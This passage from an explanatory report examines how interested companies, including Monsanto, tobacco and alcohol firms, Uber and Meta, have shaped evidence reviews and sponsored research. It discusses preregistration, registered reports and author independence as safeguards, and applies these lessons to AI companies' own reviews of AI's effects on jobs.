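Ten of the 66 signatories declared employment, paid consulting, or a role in legal or regulatory proceedings related to glyphosate within the past five years. The other 56 declared nothing. Christopher Borgert, who organised the reply, is one of the ten and has consulted for both Monsanto and Bayer. In Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026), he says that Monsanto had no part in the reply. He also told Undark he hoped Bayer or another body would cover a fee of more than $6,400 to make the reply free to read at the journal that had first accepted it.

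The review's critics also have interests to declare. The Rockefeller Family Fund paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's research, and Borgert and colleagues say the fund has links to litigation campaigns against industry.

Borgert told Undark that academics are biased too, because they struggle to publish or fund a study that finds no harm from a chemical. This is a fair criticism and a good reason for reviewers to seek out unpublished studies from every company, but the 2000 review had only Monsanto's.

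AI companies face the same limit. Google and OpenAI can each analyse their own usage records but not the other's. A company that reviewed AI's effects on work using mainly its own records could fully disclose this gap and still draw a conclusion broader than its evidence.

### Tobacco companies and plain packaging

In 2012 the UK's Department of Health asked for views on plain packaging, which removes logos and branding from cigarette packs. A systematic review that the department had commissioned found strong evidence that plain packs would be less appealing and make health warnings stand out more. The four largest tobacco companies in the UK opposed the policy in 1,521 pages of submissions.

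Hatchard, Fooks and colleagues, in *A critical evaluation of the volume, relevance and quality of evidence* (2014), listed the 143 pieces of formal research that the tobacco companies cited, including 77 used to argue that plain packaging "won't work". The researchers recorded whether each of the 77 concerned packaging, had a link to the tobacco industry and had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Two people coded every item independently and agreed 94.7% of the time.

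| | Companies' evidence on plain packaging | Companies' evidence on subjects other than packaging | Evidence in the government's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 17 | 51 | 37 |
| No apparent industry link | 3 | 47 | 37 |
| In a peer-reviewed journal | 0 | 30 | 21 |

The remaining nine items concerned tobacco packaging in general. Most of the companies' evidence about plain packs came from the industry. Their independent evidence was mostly about other topics, such as why teenagers start smoking. Hatchard and colleagues suspect that the companies included it partly to make their case look more credible. British American Tobacco, Imperial Tobacco and Philip Morris all cited research with industry links without mentioning them.

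The comparison is a little unfair to the companies. The government's reviewers searched for studies of plain packaging, so all 37 were bound to be relevant. Officials also had to consider alternatives to the policy, so the companies had reason to submit evidence on other subjects. And Hatchard and colleagues acknowledge that peer review and independence are only rough indicators of quality. But none of this explains why the companies could not cite a single peer-reviewed article on plain packaging in support of their claim.

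Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore (2014), in *'It will harm business and increase illicit trade'*, examined another 74 items that the companies had cited to argue that plain packs would damage the economy and encourage smuggling, and judged that evidence to be of poor quality too.

### Rejecting every study

*Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues, 2014) looked at how two of the companies, British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco International, dealt with the evidence against them. The team analysed 105 of the two companies' 1,264 pages and compared their quotations with the original sources.

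Experts working for Japan Tobacco International assessed 23 of the 37 studies in the government's review. The government's reviewers had rated two of the 23 as high quality and the other 21 as medium. The company's experts rejected all 23 as unreliable.

Tobacco companies dismissed the evidence for plain packaging partly by setting a standard that no study could meet. They wanted evidence of what people actually bought and smoked under plain packaging, but no country had introduced it yet. One expert's ideal study would have randomly assigned whole cities to plain or branded packs for a long period. Ulucanlar and colleagues call this unworkable, because people move between cities and would see both kinds of pack.

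The experts also dismissed each study individually for its limitations. They argued that combining flawed studies does not make them reliable, and pooling indeed cannot remove a flaw that every study shares. None of the studies could show that fewer people would smoke. But they could support the government review's more modest claim about the appeal of the packs and the prominence of the warnings.

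The companies applied their standards unevenly. They objected to studies that asked people about their beliefs and intentions, but cited studies that used the same methods when the results suited them. Japan Tobacco International criticised the government's reviewers for including three studies that it said existed only as abstracts, although none of the four companies' evidence on plain packs had passed a journal's peer review. The companies also left out their own research on packaging, which earlier lawsuits had shown to be extensive.

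Ulucanlar and colleagues counted 28 cases of misleading quotation in 15 pages from British American Tobacco, and 13 in 26 pages from Japan Tobacco International. In one, Japan Tobacco International quoted the government's reviewers as finding a "mixed" pattern but cut the rest of the sentence, where they said it tended to support a deterrent effect. In another, British American Tobacco noted that none of the main reasons people gave for quitting smoking involved packaging, but the survey had not offered packaging as an answer.

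Another team might have reached different totals, because deciding what is misleading takes judgement. One researcher did most of the coding and two colleagues checked 13% of it. When the team appraised two of the experts' critiques in detail, it also got comments from the researchers whose studies the experts had attacked. Anna Gilmore, a member of both teams, sat unpaid on the council of the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health. The misquotations are the most solid evidence, because anyone can check them against the sources.

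The government postponed its decision in July 2013, saying it wanted to see evidence from Australia. Ulucanlar and colleagues could not determine how much the submissions contributed to the delay. *Just how plain are plain tobacco packs* reports that two independent academic groups later examined the government's review and agreed that it had been carried out to a high standard. Plain packaging came fully into force in May 2017.

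### Alcohol companies in Scotland

In 2008 the Scottish government consulted on ways to cut drinking across the whole population, including a minimum price for alcohol. McCambridge, Hawkins and Holden (2013), in *Industry Use of Evidence to Influence Alcohol Policy*, compared the claims in 27 industry submissions with a leading international review of alcohol policies. Fourteen submissions contained no references, though many of them criticised the government for weak evidence.

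The industry preferred education, self-regulation and better enforcement of existing laws. The international review found education and self-regulation to be among the measures least likely to work. The Wine and Spirit Trade Association said there had been very little research on whether education changes drinking behaviour, but McCambridge and colleagues point to a large literature showing that it has limited effect.

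Several retailers promoted a scheme in St Neots, a small English town, as a model for tackling under-age drinking. The trade association reported a 94% fall in the number of under-age people caught with alcohol. Enforcement teams had found 32 offences in their first nine operations, one in the tenth and two in the eleventh. The 94% appears to compare the total for the first nine operations with the count for the last one. Offences per operation fell from about 3.6 in the first nine to 1.5 in the last two, a drop of 58%. The association also reported a 42% fall in antisocial behaviour, but it compared August with February, when fewer people spend their evenings outdoors. A reviewer who copied these percentages accurately would still overstate the scheme's success.

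McCambridge and colleagues gave examples of the industry's tactics but did not count how often each occurred, so their paper can't show how typical the St Neots figures are. They also used a single review as their benchmark, though it was the most authoritative available.

Reviewers can also select studies by where they were done. Rossow and McCambridge (2019) report in *The handling of evidence in national and local policy making* that the alcohol industry in Norway responded to evidence linking bars' opening hours to violence partly by questioning whether international research was relevant there.

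### How close the parallel is

The tobacco and alcohol submissions are the closest measured parallel to an AI company's review of a policy question, since in both cases a company with a stake in the outcome selects and weighs studies for policymakers. But a consultation response openly argues a case, whereas a company presents an evidence review as a fair weighing of the evidence. The tobacco companies also knew which answer they wanted, and researchers studied them because of their long record of distorting science. It would be unfair to assume that AI companies misquote studies at a similar rate.

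Hatchard's method applies better to AI companies' reviews than the numbers do. Anyone could list the sources in an AI company's review and record which address the question directly and which have links to the company. Peer review would be a poor test of these sources, because economists often circulate working papers for years before a journal publishes them, and by then the AI systems they study may be obsolete.

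### What a reader can check

A reader can start with the list of excluded studies, which should give a reason for each exclusion, and check mainly whether those studies favor the same conclusion. In the invented example, the list would show that both rejected studies had found no benefit. If the reviewers provide no list, the references in another review of the same question are a reasonable substitute. The list should also name the studies that the reviewers knew about but could not obtain, and who holds them. With such a list in the glyphosate case, regulators would have known which studies to request from Monsanto's competitors.

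Seeing the results under alternative rules also helps. In the invented example, the ten ways to keep three of the five studies give averages from 0.3% to 3%. Leaving out one study at a time gives averages from 1% to 2.25%, so a reader could be fairly confident that the positive average doesn't depend on any single study, but not about its size. Reviewers can run these checks in minutes. If they don't, readers can run them in a spreadsheet, provided the review includes each study's estimate and standard error. Readers should also check which of a study's figures the reviewers extracted, particularly if the company used its own AI model to do the extraction, as Anthropic did in its retraining review.

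Finally, a review should state who funded each study. Hatchard's team had to read funding statements, search the web and consult an archive of tobacco industry documents to find out, and few readers will do that. If the review lists the funders, readers can average the independent studies separately. Suppose the company that sells the invented training programme had paid for the studies that found 4% and 2%. The other three would average 0.7%. With so few studies, the gap could easily be chance, but it would be a good reason to check how the company's studies measured earnings.

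None of these checks would catch misquotations, and looking for them is slow. Ulucanlar's team needed 26 working days to check 105 pages. A reader with an hour could look up the few sources behind the claim that matters most to the company.

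## What preregistration can and cannot prevent

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan of the question, rules and analysis before doing the work. Readers can then compare the finished review with the plan. In the invented example of five retraining studies, reviewers who had promised to include working papers could not drop the two with the worst results without readers being able to tell.

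In a full plan, reviewers commit to an exact question, a search, rules for including studies, one main outcome, a method for averaging the results and the checks they will run afterwards.

Reviewers can file the plan with a public registry, which records the date. The main registry for systematic reviews, the University of York's PROSPERO, accepts only reviews with a health-related outcome. It would accept a review of whether job loss harms mental health but not one of whether retraining raises wages. The Open Science Framework, a free website for researchers in any field, would accept both.

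Most of the evidence on whether plans work comes from single studies, so it applies to reviews only by analogy.

### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier teams had registered their trial before publishing it, and all of the later ones had.

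Trial teams measure many outcomes, and a team that hasn't named its main one in advance can promote whichever turned out best. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, about half of the trials might have reported a success, close to the earlier 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations. Researchers used placebos about equally often in both periods, so the later drugs did not face tougher comparisons. Industry support had not disappeared either, since companies had contributed funds or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials. Better ordinary care is harder to rule out, because a new drug has less to add when patients are already doing well. The institute had also become directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials.

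Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as preregistered if the team registered it before publication. But 12 of the 25 later trials began before the 1997 law that created the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, so those teams cannot have registered at the outset. Registration might still have limited their choice of what to report, but it cannot have influenced how they first designed their trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that they cannot show cause and effect, and that their conclusions may not apply to industry-run trials.

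### The same drugs, with and without the maker's money

Different funders often test the same pair of psychiatric drugs against each other, and *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares their results. Wyeth, for example, paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

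In Oostrom's sample of antidepressant and antipsychotic trials, a drug looked 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its maker was involved than when the same drug was tested against the same rivals without the maker. That gap is about half the average advantage of a drug over the comparison arm, which was 0.35. Trial length, dose and type of patient explained almost none of it. Selective publication explained much more, because trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well. Oostrom estimates that unpublished trials could account for between half and nine-tenths of the gap, though the estimate relies on assumptions about trials that nobody outside the companies has seen.

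In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began refusing trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. The sponsor's advantage was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published before the change and about 0.07 in those published after it. Oostrom also found an advantage of 0.19 in unregistered trials and about zero in registered ones, but this difference is less certain (significant only at the 10% level).

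This is the best evidence that registration reduces a sponsor effect, but the reduction could have other causes. A 2007 US law required researchers to report their results, and attitudes to openness were changing at the same time. Oostrom says it is difficult to separate these causes. Registration also did not get most results published. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, Oostrom's sample had results for 23%.

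A registered drug trial leaves a record even if its results are never published. AI companies' reviews leave no such record, so outsiders don't know how many reviews Google or OpenAI have begun and dropped. If the companies registered every review, anyone could count the plans that never led to a report. But medical journals could enforce registration because drug companies need journals to publish their trials, while an AI company can post a review on its own website whether or not it registered a plan.

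### Registration without a detailed plan

Preregistration can mean anything from a few lines about a forthcoming study to a long document that specifies every calculation. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, tested whether the difference matters. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They looked for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one comes out significant. The usual sign is an excess of results just past the significance threshold and a shortage just below it.

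Registration alone made no meaningful difference. Among registered trials, a significant result was 1.65 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one, and among the others the figure was 1.67. Within the registered group, however, the detail of the plan mattered:

| Registered economics trials | With a full analysis plan | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| How many times as likely a significant result was to be published | 1.38 | 2.09 |
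| Share of near-threshold results that were just significant | about 10 percentage points lower | (comparison group) |

These are associations, and careful economists may be more likely both to write a full plan and to avoid p-hacking. Brodeur and colleagues also counted any trial registered before it ended as preregistered, so some teams could have seen early data before registering. Only 29 of the 314 articles concerned trials registered before they started.

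Evidence from medical research is mixed on this point. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) found a suspicious jump in results at the 5% significance threshold among drug trials that companies had not preregistered. Brodeur and colleagues cite unpublished 2015 work in which Fang and Humphreys compared medical journals before and after the registration rules and found no change near the thresholds. Perhaps the registrations they studied contained too little detail to constrain researchers.

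If an economist at an AI company posts a paragraph on the Open Science Framework saying that the team will review the evidence on AI and jobs, that is unlikely to reassure an informed reader. The reader needs to know what the team would have had to do differently if it had disliked the results.

### When researchers depart from the plan

A plan constrains researchers only if someone compares it with what they publish. Brodeur and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Franco and others made this comparison for social science experiments. About 40% of the published reports omitted some of the experimental conditions, and about 70% omitted some of the outcomes. Ofosu and Posner, whom Brodeur's team also cites, read 195 plans in economics and political science and judged them not comprehensive enough to serve their purpose.

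Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that researchers routinely depart from their plans without disclosing it, or in ways that are hard to spot. Even disclosed departures can be numerous. One of the 2020 election studies that Meta ran with academics listed three dozen.

These figures cannot be applied to evidence reviews, whose authors work under different pressures. Reviewers often have good reason to depart from the plan, because they cannot know in advance what the literature contains. If the plan names earnings after three years as the main outcome and no study followed people for that long, the reviewer has to use another outcome. But a reviewer who has just seen an unwelcome average has the same temptation to change the plan as a trial team. Readers can check a reviewer's departures more easily than a trial team's, because the underlying studies are usually public and anyone can recalculate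 the average under the original plan.

Brodeur's own team handled this well. It wrote its plan after collecting the test statistics but before recording which trials had registered, so it could not yet know the answer. It later added an unplanned test on whether researchers had discussed their sample size, and told readers to treat that finding as exploratory.

### What reviewers and companies know beforehand

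Most reviewers know the main studies before they write the review plan, which is usually why they are qualified to review them. An economist who has followed research on retraining for ten years knows roughly which studies found gains and which did not, and could choose inclusion rules that favor either answer. Those rules would look proper in a dated plan. Preregistration stops reviewers from changing the rules later, but it can't show that they chose the rules without knowing the results.

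The difficulty is greater when a company holds the data. A drug company has to wait for its trial to finish, but an AI company's records of how people use its models already exist. Its staff can analyse them in March, find a version of the analysis that looks good, and register a plan for it in April. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology companies can test designs in private and abandon a project after a first look at the results. If the company had not yet registered the project, a registry would have no record of it.

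Independent researchers often have to reanalyse old datasets because platforms restrict access to new ones, and some advocates of preregistration consider it unsuitable for data that already exist. Readers who treat unregistered work as weak may then trust a company's study over an independent one for reasons that have little to do with quality. A company's reviewers could also make preregistration a condition for including a study, which would sound rigorous but could exclude much of the independent evidence.

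### Registered reports and the Instagram project

A registered report is a stricter form of preregistration, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Referees judge the question and methods while the researchers can still change them, then check that the finished report follows the plan. Because publication no longer depends on the findings, the researchers have less reason to look for an exciting result, and it is harder for them or the journal to leave a dull one unpublished.

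In January 2024, Meta and the Center for Open Science (2024), the non-profit that runs the Open Science Framework, announced a pilot that applies this model to Meta's data. Academics would study Instagram and the well-being of teenagers and young adults, and the Center's journal would publish their work whatever they found. The Center has since selected four teams.

The organisers gave Meta little say over the studies. According to the Center for Open Science's *How to Submit*, an academic editorial board scored the proposals without knowing who had written them, and a lottery would choose among them if too many qualified. The researchers recruit their own participants, and Meta takes no part in the design or analysis. Meta decides which data to release, but without seeing the researchers' names or hypotheses, so it cannot easily refuse data to a study whose result it fears.

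But Meta restricted the data before anyone submitted a proposal. Meta's *User Guide for the Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* (2026) lists what researchers can have, with participants' consent: when people opened the app, what type of post they viewed, when they liked or commented, and whether they used safety settings. It rules out the text and images of posts, comments and messages, the content of advertisements, demographic information and "any inferred metrics". Each consent covers at most 30 days of data, so researchers running a longer study have to ask participants again.

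Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that the missing data are the most important. They cite Meta's internal finding that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of the feeds of teenagers with body image problems, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. A researcher in the pilot can measure how long a girl spent watching short videos, but cannot tell from Instagram's data whether they were about dieting or football. If harm depends on what teenagers see, a careful study of their viewing time could find very little harm.

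The Center for Open Science doesn't seem to have replied to the critics directly. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says that Meta chose the data by weighing their usefulness for research against feasibility and the privacy of participants and other users. Privacy is a serious reason to withhold the posts in a teenager's feed, because they belong to other people who never agreed to take part. It is a weaker reason to withhold a simple figure, such as the share of posts on dieting, which would identify nobody. The ban on inferred metrics presumably covers such figures, since Meta would need software to classify the posts.

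Researchers can work around the gap by asking teenagers what they saw, although people remember this poorly, or by asking Meta for data that are not on its list. If the board accepts their plan, both the request and Meta's answer become public by default, which would let outsiders see what Meta refused. But researchers must make the request before the referees finish reviewing the plan. If a referee then says the study needs other data, the researchers can add only items already on Meta's list.

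The call for proposals also influenced the questions. The Center for Open Science required each study to fit at least one of four areas. Three concern comparisons: between Instagram use and other things associated with teenagers' health, between countries, and between other large groups. The fourth concerns why any associations exist. These are reasonable subjects, and the fourth leaves room for work on how Instagram causes harm, but none directly addresses what would happen if Meta changed the product.

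The project therefore limits Meta's influence on the results much more than on the choice of questions. Referees can improve a plan within the limits of the available data, and the promise to publish means that a finding of harm should appear if there is one, but neither safeguard can supply data that Meta has ruled out. An AI company could set up the same arrangement with its usage records. If it left out its coding agents, as Google did in its usage study, readers would still learn little from four excellent registered reports about how much work AI fully automates.

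Slowness is another drawback. The partners planned a two-year pilot, and almost three years after the announcement none of the four teams appears to have published results. A legislator deciding on a response to AI job losses can't wait that long, and the models in the study would be obsolete by then.

### A useful plan for an AI company's review

A company could avoid most of that delay by filing a detailed plan for its review in a public registry and publishing the review itself. The plan must be specific enough for a reader to tell when the reviewers have broken it. The table compares vague entries with ones that would bind the reviewers, using a hypothetical review of wage insurance, one of the remedies in Anthropic's policy framework.

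| Part of the plan | Too vague to bind anyone | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does wage insurance help displaced workers? | Does it raise their total income over three years, compared with spending the same money on unemployment benefits? |
| Search | Major databases and relevant reports | Three named databases, the exact search terms, a closing date, and requests to named agencies for unpublished evaluations |
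| Inclusion | High-quality studies | Randomised trials, and comparisons of eligible with ineligible workers, from any country or year, including working papers |
| Main outcome | Employment and earnings | Income in the third year after job loss, or the nearest later year that the study reports |
| Pooling | Meta-analysis where appropriate | A random-effects average, or no average if there are fewer than four studies |
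| Checks | Sensitivity analyses | Repeat the average without each study in turn, and without studies linked to AI companies |
| Conclusion | An overall judgement of the evidence | Call the policy effective only if the whole confidence interval lies above $500 a year |

The last row in the plan prevents reviewers from describing a small, uncertain gain as a success. The $500 figure here is arbitrary, and a real team would have to justify its own.

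The authors should also say what they already know. They can list the studies they have read, any averages they have calculated, and any analysis of the company's own data on the same subject, including abandoned work. Better still, a colleague who has not read the studies could write the inclusion rules. If the team will use an AI model to find studies or extract numbers, the plan should include the model's name, its instructions and how people will check its work.

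Even a detailed plan cannot correct a slanted question, so the company should publish a draft and invite objections for a few weeks before the work starts. A trade union might ask why the team is reviewing wage insurance and not limits on the pace of automation. The final plan can list the remedies the team considered and left out, with a reason for each. It should also record which answer would suit the company.

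The team will probably have to change its preregistered plan. The team should date and explain each change and, where possible, report the result under both the original rule and the new one.

Finally, the company should commit to publishing the review by a stated date, whatever it finds. If staff abandon the work, they should explain why on the registry page and release what they have. Most of the antidepressant trials in Oostrom's count were missing results, which shows why registration needs this promise. The plan should be on an outside registry, because a company can edit or delete pages on its own website. A company could still break the promise, but the dated entry would remain, and any journalist could ask what happened to the review.

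## Independent coauthors and control over publication

If a company shelves a review it promised to publish, its own employees may be the only people who know. A coauthor who works elsewhere would also know and could complain in public, since the company cannot fire them and they have a separate reputation to protect. Outside coauthors also bring skills that company teams lack, and they get data they could not otherwise see. Bak-Coleman and colleagues severely criticize the technology industry but do not call for a ban on such partnerships.

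Outside names alone guarantee little, though. The glyphosate review that Monsanto's staff apparently helped to write had no Monsanto authors at all.

### What "independent" can mean

People call an author independent for at least four different reasons:

- The sponsor does not employ the author, and so cannot fire them.
- The sponsor does not pay the author through fees, grants or free use of its products.
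- The author chooses the methods, including the data, the comparisons and the outcomes.
- The author can publish whatever the results show, without the sponsor's approval.

An author can have any of these freedoms without the others. Suppose a company gives a professor data but no money, decides which records to release and approves the design. The professor has no financial tie to declare, yet the company strongly influences what the study can find. Another professor might take a $1 million grant under a contract that leaves every decision about methods and publication to the professor. In the survey by Barrios's team, letting a company review the results before release reduced trust in a paper more than a $1 million consulting fee did.

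Payments to researchers can be hard to check. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received funding or fellowships from the company, but a search of a large publication database found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's money. The first figure is a count of people and the second a count of papers, and some recipients may never have published the funded work. But most active researchers publish several papers, so the gap suggests that many authors do not disclose the funding.

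### How selection works without corruption

A coauthor can have all four freedoms and still favor the sponsor's position, because the sponsor chose the coauthor. This is called industrial selection, and it may explain why the sugar industry went to Harvard nutritionists whose results already suited it. In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, Holman and Bruner use the history of medicine and formal models to argue that industry money can bias a whole field without corrupting anyone in it, when researchers use different methods and the field rewards merit.

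In a hypothetical field of ten honest economists who study retraining, three use a method that tends to find earnings gains of 4%, and seven use one that tends to find 1%. Each has written one paper. A company that wants retraining to work funds the three, who hire assistants and write four papers each in the next round. The other seven again write one each. The funded economists are 30% of the researchers but produce 12 of the 19 new papers, or 63%.

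Suppose universities fill the next ten posts in proportion to the number of papers published using each method. About six go to people who use the favoured method. If the company funds all six, those researchers write 24 of the next 28 papers.

| | Researchers using the favoured method | Their papers | Their share of all papers | Average gain across papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the funding | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 1.9% |
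| After the funding | 3 of 10 | 12 of 19 | 63% | 2.9% |
| Next generation, also funded | 6 of 10 | 24 of 28 | 86% | 3.6% |

A reviewer who gave every paper equal weight would see the average gain nearly double, although nobody had changed a method or a result. Preregistration would not prevent this, because all the economists would follow their plans.

The example exaggerates, since a grant rarely quadruples anyone's output. The favoured method might be the better one, in which case the company's money would have improved the literature by luck. A reviewer can protect against selection by averaging the results within each method before combining the averages. The 4% and the 1% would then be visible at every stage, and the reviewer would have to explain the difference.

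Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how drug companies funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to find that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and how many of those scientists became prominent as a result. They expect something similar in technology research, because leading journals favor studies with large datasets and technology companies decide who gets the data. The blind scoring and lottery in the Instagram project were an attempt to take that choice away from Meta.

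### Uber's drivers

In December 2014 the ride-hailing company Uber approached Alan Krueger, a Princeton labour economist who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. Krueger told The Daily Princetonian (*Krueger paper on Uber receives push back*, 2015) that Uber wanted an "independent analysis" of a survey of its drivers and of its own records. He thought Uber knew of his earlier research on occupational licensing, the rules about who may do a job. Uber was fighting taxi regulators over such rules, so its choice of Krueger may have been a mild case of selection.

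Krueger wrote *An Analysis of the Labor Market for Uber's Driver-Partners* (2015) with Jonathan Hall, Uber's head of policy research. They disclosed in a footnote that Krueger was under contract to Uber and had "full discretion over the content of the report". Timothy Taylor, an economics editor who had once worked for Krueger, said more plainly in Conversable Economist's *Who Are the Uber Drivers* (2015) that Uber had paid Krueger.

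Krueger was not an employee and could write what he liked, but Uber paid him, and he had only limited control over the evidence. Uber had hired a polling firm to survey the drivers, and Uber's staff held the records.

The paper was good news for Uber. In the 2014 survey, 78% of drivers were satisfied with the company, and 79% preferred being independent contractors to being employees. Contractor status was worth a lot to Uber, because employers must pay employees a minimum wage.

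Four years later, the *ILR Review*, which had printed the final version, published a 30-page critique titled *Too Good to Be True* (Berg and Johnston, 2019). Janine Berg was an economist at the International Labour Organization and Hannah Johnston was a doctoral student. They objected to the survey, the earnings figures and claims they thought went beyond the data.

Only 11% of the drivers invited to the 2014 survey completed it. Hall and Krueger checked whether these 601 drivers were typical and found that their average hours and hourly earnings were close to those of all drivers. The check was sensible, but it can't show whether they were as satisfied as other drivers. *Uber and irresistibly interesting data* reports that Berg and Johnston cited *Newsweek* interviews with drivers who said they would not have answered, including one who feared retaliation from Uber.

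The wording of the contractor question is a more serious problem. One option was to be an employee with a minimum wage and benefits, but "you would not have the flexibility to set your own schedule". The other was to be a contractor with flexible hours and no benefits. *A leading economist who took Uber's money and delivered favorable results* prints both options in full and points out that American employers are free to offer employees flexible hours. Drivers who wanted both a minimum wage and a flexible schedule had no answer to choose. Hall and Krueger quoted the question but described the options only as an employment relationship and a contractor relationship, so readers could not have spotted the flaw.

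Dean Baker, an economist at a Washington think tank, complained in 2015 that Uber had not shared how many miles its drivers drove. Without that number, nobody could estimate what drivers earned after paying for their cars. Krueger replied that they made as much as taxi drivers even after expenses.

Uber later supplied location data from a random sample of driving days in each city. In a revised version of the paper, Hall and Krueger (2016) used the data to estimate that a medium-sized car cost a part-time driver $3.60 an hour and a full-time driver $4.79, or more with insurance. The table subtracts these costs from average hourly earnings in October 2015 and compares the result with the wages of employed taxi drivers and chauffeurs.

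| | Uber, before car costs | Uber, after part-time costs | Uber, after full-time costs | Taxi drivers and chauffeurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | $20.86 | $17.26 | $16.07 | $12.96 |
| Chicago | $16.23 | $12.63 | $11.44 | $12.54 |
| Los Angeles | $18.43 | $14.83 | $13.64 | $14.53 |
| New York | $23.69 | $20.09 | $18.90 | $15.74 |
| San Francisco | $23.87 | $20.27 | $19.08 | $13.92 |
| Washington | $18.45 | $14.85 | $13.66 | $14.26 |
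| All 20 surveyed markets | $19.35 | $15.75 | $14.56 | $12.56 |

Hall and Krueger concluded that the average Uber driver probably earned at least as much as the average taxi driver. Their numbers support this for the 20 markets together, and for part-time drivers in all six cities, though the margin in Chicago was only nine cents. A full-time driver with a medium-sized car would have earned less than a taxi driver in Chicago, Los Angeles and Washington, a comparison the paper did not report.

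Berg and Johnston thought even these costs were too low. Hall and Krueger had left out the extra payroll tax that self-employed people pay, which could take up to about a dollar an hour, and had used national average car costs for expensive cities. Other choices made Uber's drivers look worse off than they were. Hall and Krueger left out bonuses and tax deductions, and they counted every hour with the app open as work, even if the driver was running errands or using a rival's app. On balance, the earnings claim looks roughly fair for part-time drivers in 2015 and too strong for full-time ones.

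The critics also said the data were out of date. World Economics Association's *How UBER Money Dominates and Distorts Economic Research on Ride–Hailing Platforms* reports that Uber cut drivers' pay in many markets after the original study period. Krueger answered that no data on the cuts had existed at the time, and that he did not expect them to lower earnings. The revised paper gives his expectation some support, because average hourly earnings showed no trend between June 2014 and October 2015 while fares fell. It attributes this to some drivers leaving when fares drop and the rest spending less time waiting for passengers.

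Hall and Krueger (2019) answered the critique in the same issue, in *Reply to the Comment by Berg and Johnston*. According to Berg and Johnston, speakers had already cited the study in congressional hearings and at a Federal Trade Commission workshop, and California's state treasurer had listed it online as peer-reviewed work.

### What the leaked files added

In 2022 Mark MacGann, Uber's former chief lobbyist in Europe, leaked more than 124,000 company documents to *The Guardian*. ProMarket's *Relationships With Academics Is at the Center of the Uber Files Revelations* (2022) reports that Uber had offered leading economists six-figure sums and exclusive data, and that it regarded the resulting studies as part of its lobbying. Krueger's fee was $100,000, according to *Uber and irresistibly interesting data*.

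Readers of the 2015 paper already knew that Krueger had a contract with Uber, but the leak revealed the size of the payment and how Uber used the work. The Nation's opinion column *The Best Economists Uber Could Buy* quotes an internal email that described Krueger as helpful with the press.

The files are more damaging to Augustin Landier, an economist at the Toulouse School of Economics. He offered Uber a €100,000 report that would be "actionable for direct PR" and would prove the company's positive economic role. He had promised the conclusion, or something close to it, before writing the report. In March 2016 the *Financial Times* drew on his work for an article about Uber as a way out of France's poor suburbs, without telling readers who had sponsored the work.

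None of this shows that Krueger changed a number to please Uber. The economist Justin Wolfers defended him by saying that the data attracted him, not the fee. *Uber and irresistibly interesting data* replies that the survey was too basic to tempt anyone who wasn't being paid. Exclusive data can also be a reward, so the argument about motive matters less than it seems. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago and one of Barrios's coauthors, asked in 2019 whether it was a coincidence that the studies Uber supplied with data tended to make the company look good.

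Zingales had in mind a dispute over a 2018 working paper from the university's Stigler Center, which publishes ProMarket. The paper estimated that traffic deaths rose by 3% after Uber and its rival Lyft entered a city. Uber called the method flawed but declined to share data that could have tested the estimate.

Researchers who work without the company can also be badly wrong. An MIT study in 2018 put the median profit of ride-hailing drivers at $3.37 an hour. After Uber challenged it, the researcher Stephen Zoepf acknowledged a mistaken assumption about drivers' revenue, and one of his new calculations gave a median of $10, according to Fortune (2018). He blamed the lack of public data and asked Uber to help make an open assessment. Zoepf had every freedom listed above except access to the data. Anyone reviewing drivers' pay in early 2018 would have had to choose between an estimate produced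 with Uber's involvement and an independent one that was wrong.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

Meta gave academics more control than Uber did. During the 2020 US presidential election, it worked with outside social scientists on experiments that changed what people saw on Facebook and Instagram. The first papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech* reports that the papers found that the platforms' algorithms strongly affect what people see, but that the changes tested did not shift political attitudes.

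The academics had the final say over the papers' conclusions. Meta held all the data and provided only certain kinds, according to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook's Algorithm Is 'Influential' but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that Meta had to approve every experimental design. The two academics who led the project already had ties to the company. They could choose their own team, but only from people who had taken part in Social Science One, an earlier Meta data-sharing programme.

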